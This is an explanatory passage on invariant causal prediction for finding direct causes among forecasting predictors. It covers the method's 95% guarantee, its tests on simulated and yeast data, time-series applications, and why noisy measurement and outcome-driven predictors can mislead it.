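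1. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, fit a regression for the outcome.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in all environments, and reject the set if they are not.
3. Report only the predictors that belong to every set that survives.

If the surviving sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, the method reports only A, the one predictor in all three. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes in at most 5% of samples. Whenever the true set survives, it contains every predictor common to all the surviving sets. The method therefore has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes, though it may miss many real ones.

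Peters and colleagues tested this on 100 kinds of simulated system. Their method made a false selection in no more than about 5% of datasets, as intended, while every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. In each of the 100 systems, their method was also more successful at finding the exact set of causes than keeping every predictor with a significant regression coefficient. That comparison is somewhat unfair to forecasting regressions, because some of the simulated predictors were effects of the outcome, which is impossible when the predictors precede it.

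They also used data on 6,170 yeast genes from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. For each gene, they chose ten candidate causes with a prediction method, applied the invariance test, and checked the results against deletions left out of the analysis. Six of the eight reported causal pairs were correct, compared with one or two of the top eight pairs ranked by correlation. Random guessing would have been right about 9% of the time. When they used the LASSO to choose the candidates, five of eight pairs were correct. These are good results, but eight pairs are a tiny fraction of the real effects in the data.

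### What invariance needs

The environments must differ in ways that affect the predictors. With a single environment, every set of predictors can look invariant, including the empty set, so the method identifies no causes. Random subsamples of a single period don't differ in this way, so they don't help.

The changes must not act directly on the outcome, and researchers must not define the environments by the outcome, for example by comparing recessions with expansions. The direct causes must also be in the dataset. The method can still work when some causes are unobserved, but the version above doesn't work if those causes differ between environments.

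The credit example shows why this last condition matters. Suppose the government changes its lending programme more in a second period, which raises the variance of access to credit from 1 to 4. If the records were perfect, the coefficient on the programme alone would be 1 in both periods. With noisy records, it rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The coefficient on advertisements alone rises only from 0.91 to 0.98, which is hard to detect. The table shows what the method would usually report if it directly tested for equal coefficients and error variances.

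| Observations in each period | Perfect records of the programme | Noisy records of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nothing | Advertisements |
| 10,000 | The programme | Nothing |

The method finds the cause when the records are perfect and there is enough data, but with noisy records and 200 observations it rejects the programme and reports the by-product. The 95% guarantee does not cover this case because the true cause is not among the recorded predictors.

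An education example in Peters and colleagues' paper raises a similar question. They divided 4,739 US pupils by whether they lived near a four-year college and looked for causes of getting a degree. Their method selected test scores and whether the father had a college degree. Peters and colleagues find a causal effect of test scores plausible, but a score is also a proxy for what a pupil knows, so changing only the score might have little effect.

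Another obstacle is that Kohns and Szendrei's 229 predictors form far too many sets to test. Peters and colleagues suggest reducing the candidates with the LASSO first, but the guarantee then holds only if this step is very likely to keep all the direct causes. If it keeps them all with 95% probability, the overall guarantee falls from 95% to 90%. In the credit example, the LASSO could drop the programme before the invariance test.

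### Invariance over time

Pfister and colleagues developed a version for time series that does not require the researcher to define the environments. It includes past values of all the series in every regression and tests whether the relationship between the outcome and each set of current predictors stays the same over time. The method relies on changes in how the predictors behave. In its basic form, it assumes a fixed linear relationship with normally distributed errors.

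This is a demanding assumption for economic data, because a new policy or a crisis may change both the predictors and how the economy responds to them. If the outcome's own equation changes, the method will tend to reject every set of predictors and return none. If unobserved variables influence both the predictors and the outcome, a weaker guarantee holds under further assumptions, and the method may return indirect causes as well as direct ones.

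Pfister and colleagues applied the method to monthly changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017. With four months of past values, three of their five tests identified the same two causes out of nine candidates: Swiss GDP and the share of the Swiss National Bank's assets held in foreign currency investments. The researchers find this result plausible because the bank buys foreign currency to weaken the franc, but they present the analysis only as an illustration.

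The GDP series is in euros and is built using the monthly exchange rate, so part of its movement comes from the outcome itself. The share of foreign investments may have the same problem, because a weaker franc raises their value in francs. The method does not allow the outcome to affect its supposed causes, so a researcher would need to remove these links before interpreting the result.

Researchers can seldom check such findings without an intervention. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that causal discovery is difficult to validate with the data at hand, which leaves analysts unsure whether to trust the result. Researchers in the yeast study could check their findings against hundreds of gene deletions, but macroeconomists have no comparable set of interventions.

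### Using a list to suggest causes

A retained set can still suggest useful hypotheses. It reduces hundreds of series to a few that contain information about the outcome, and the yeast study suggests that predictive screening followed by a causal test can work much better than ranking by correlation. A linear regression with unlimited data would give non-zero coefficients only to direct causes if the dataset contained every relevant variable, measured without error, and the predictors came before the outcome.

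Real datasets fall short of this, so researchers should look for causes beyond the retained predictors. What they should investigate depends on why the model might have retained a given predictor.

| Retained predictor | Why it may predict the outcome | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' advertisements | They reflect access to credit | Better records of the policies that change access to credit |
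| Share prices | Investors anticipate growth | The news that changes investors' expectations |
| The central bank's interest rate | The bank reacts to its own forecasts | Changes in the rate that those forecasts do not explain |
| Building permits | They transmit the effect of mortgage rates | The effect of mortgage rates in a model without permits |

In the first and last rows, the more useful variable for policy may be one the model dropped. A researcher should therefore also list plausible causes that poor measurement or an intermediate variable could have hidden, and examine them whether or not the model retained them.

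Researchers should test a hypothesis on different data from those that suggested it, such as data from another country or a later period. Otherwise, any chance correlation that led the model to retain the predictor will also count in its favour in the test. New data alone are not enough, though, because advertisements would predict growth in the new sample too, whether or not they cause it. The researcher also needs a change in the proposed cause that did not come from other influences on the outcome. In the credit example, a lending programme that the government introduced in randomly chosen regions would provide one. If growth rose in those regions relative to the others, that would be evidence that the programme raised growth, even if every forecasting model had dropped credit as a predictor.
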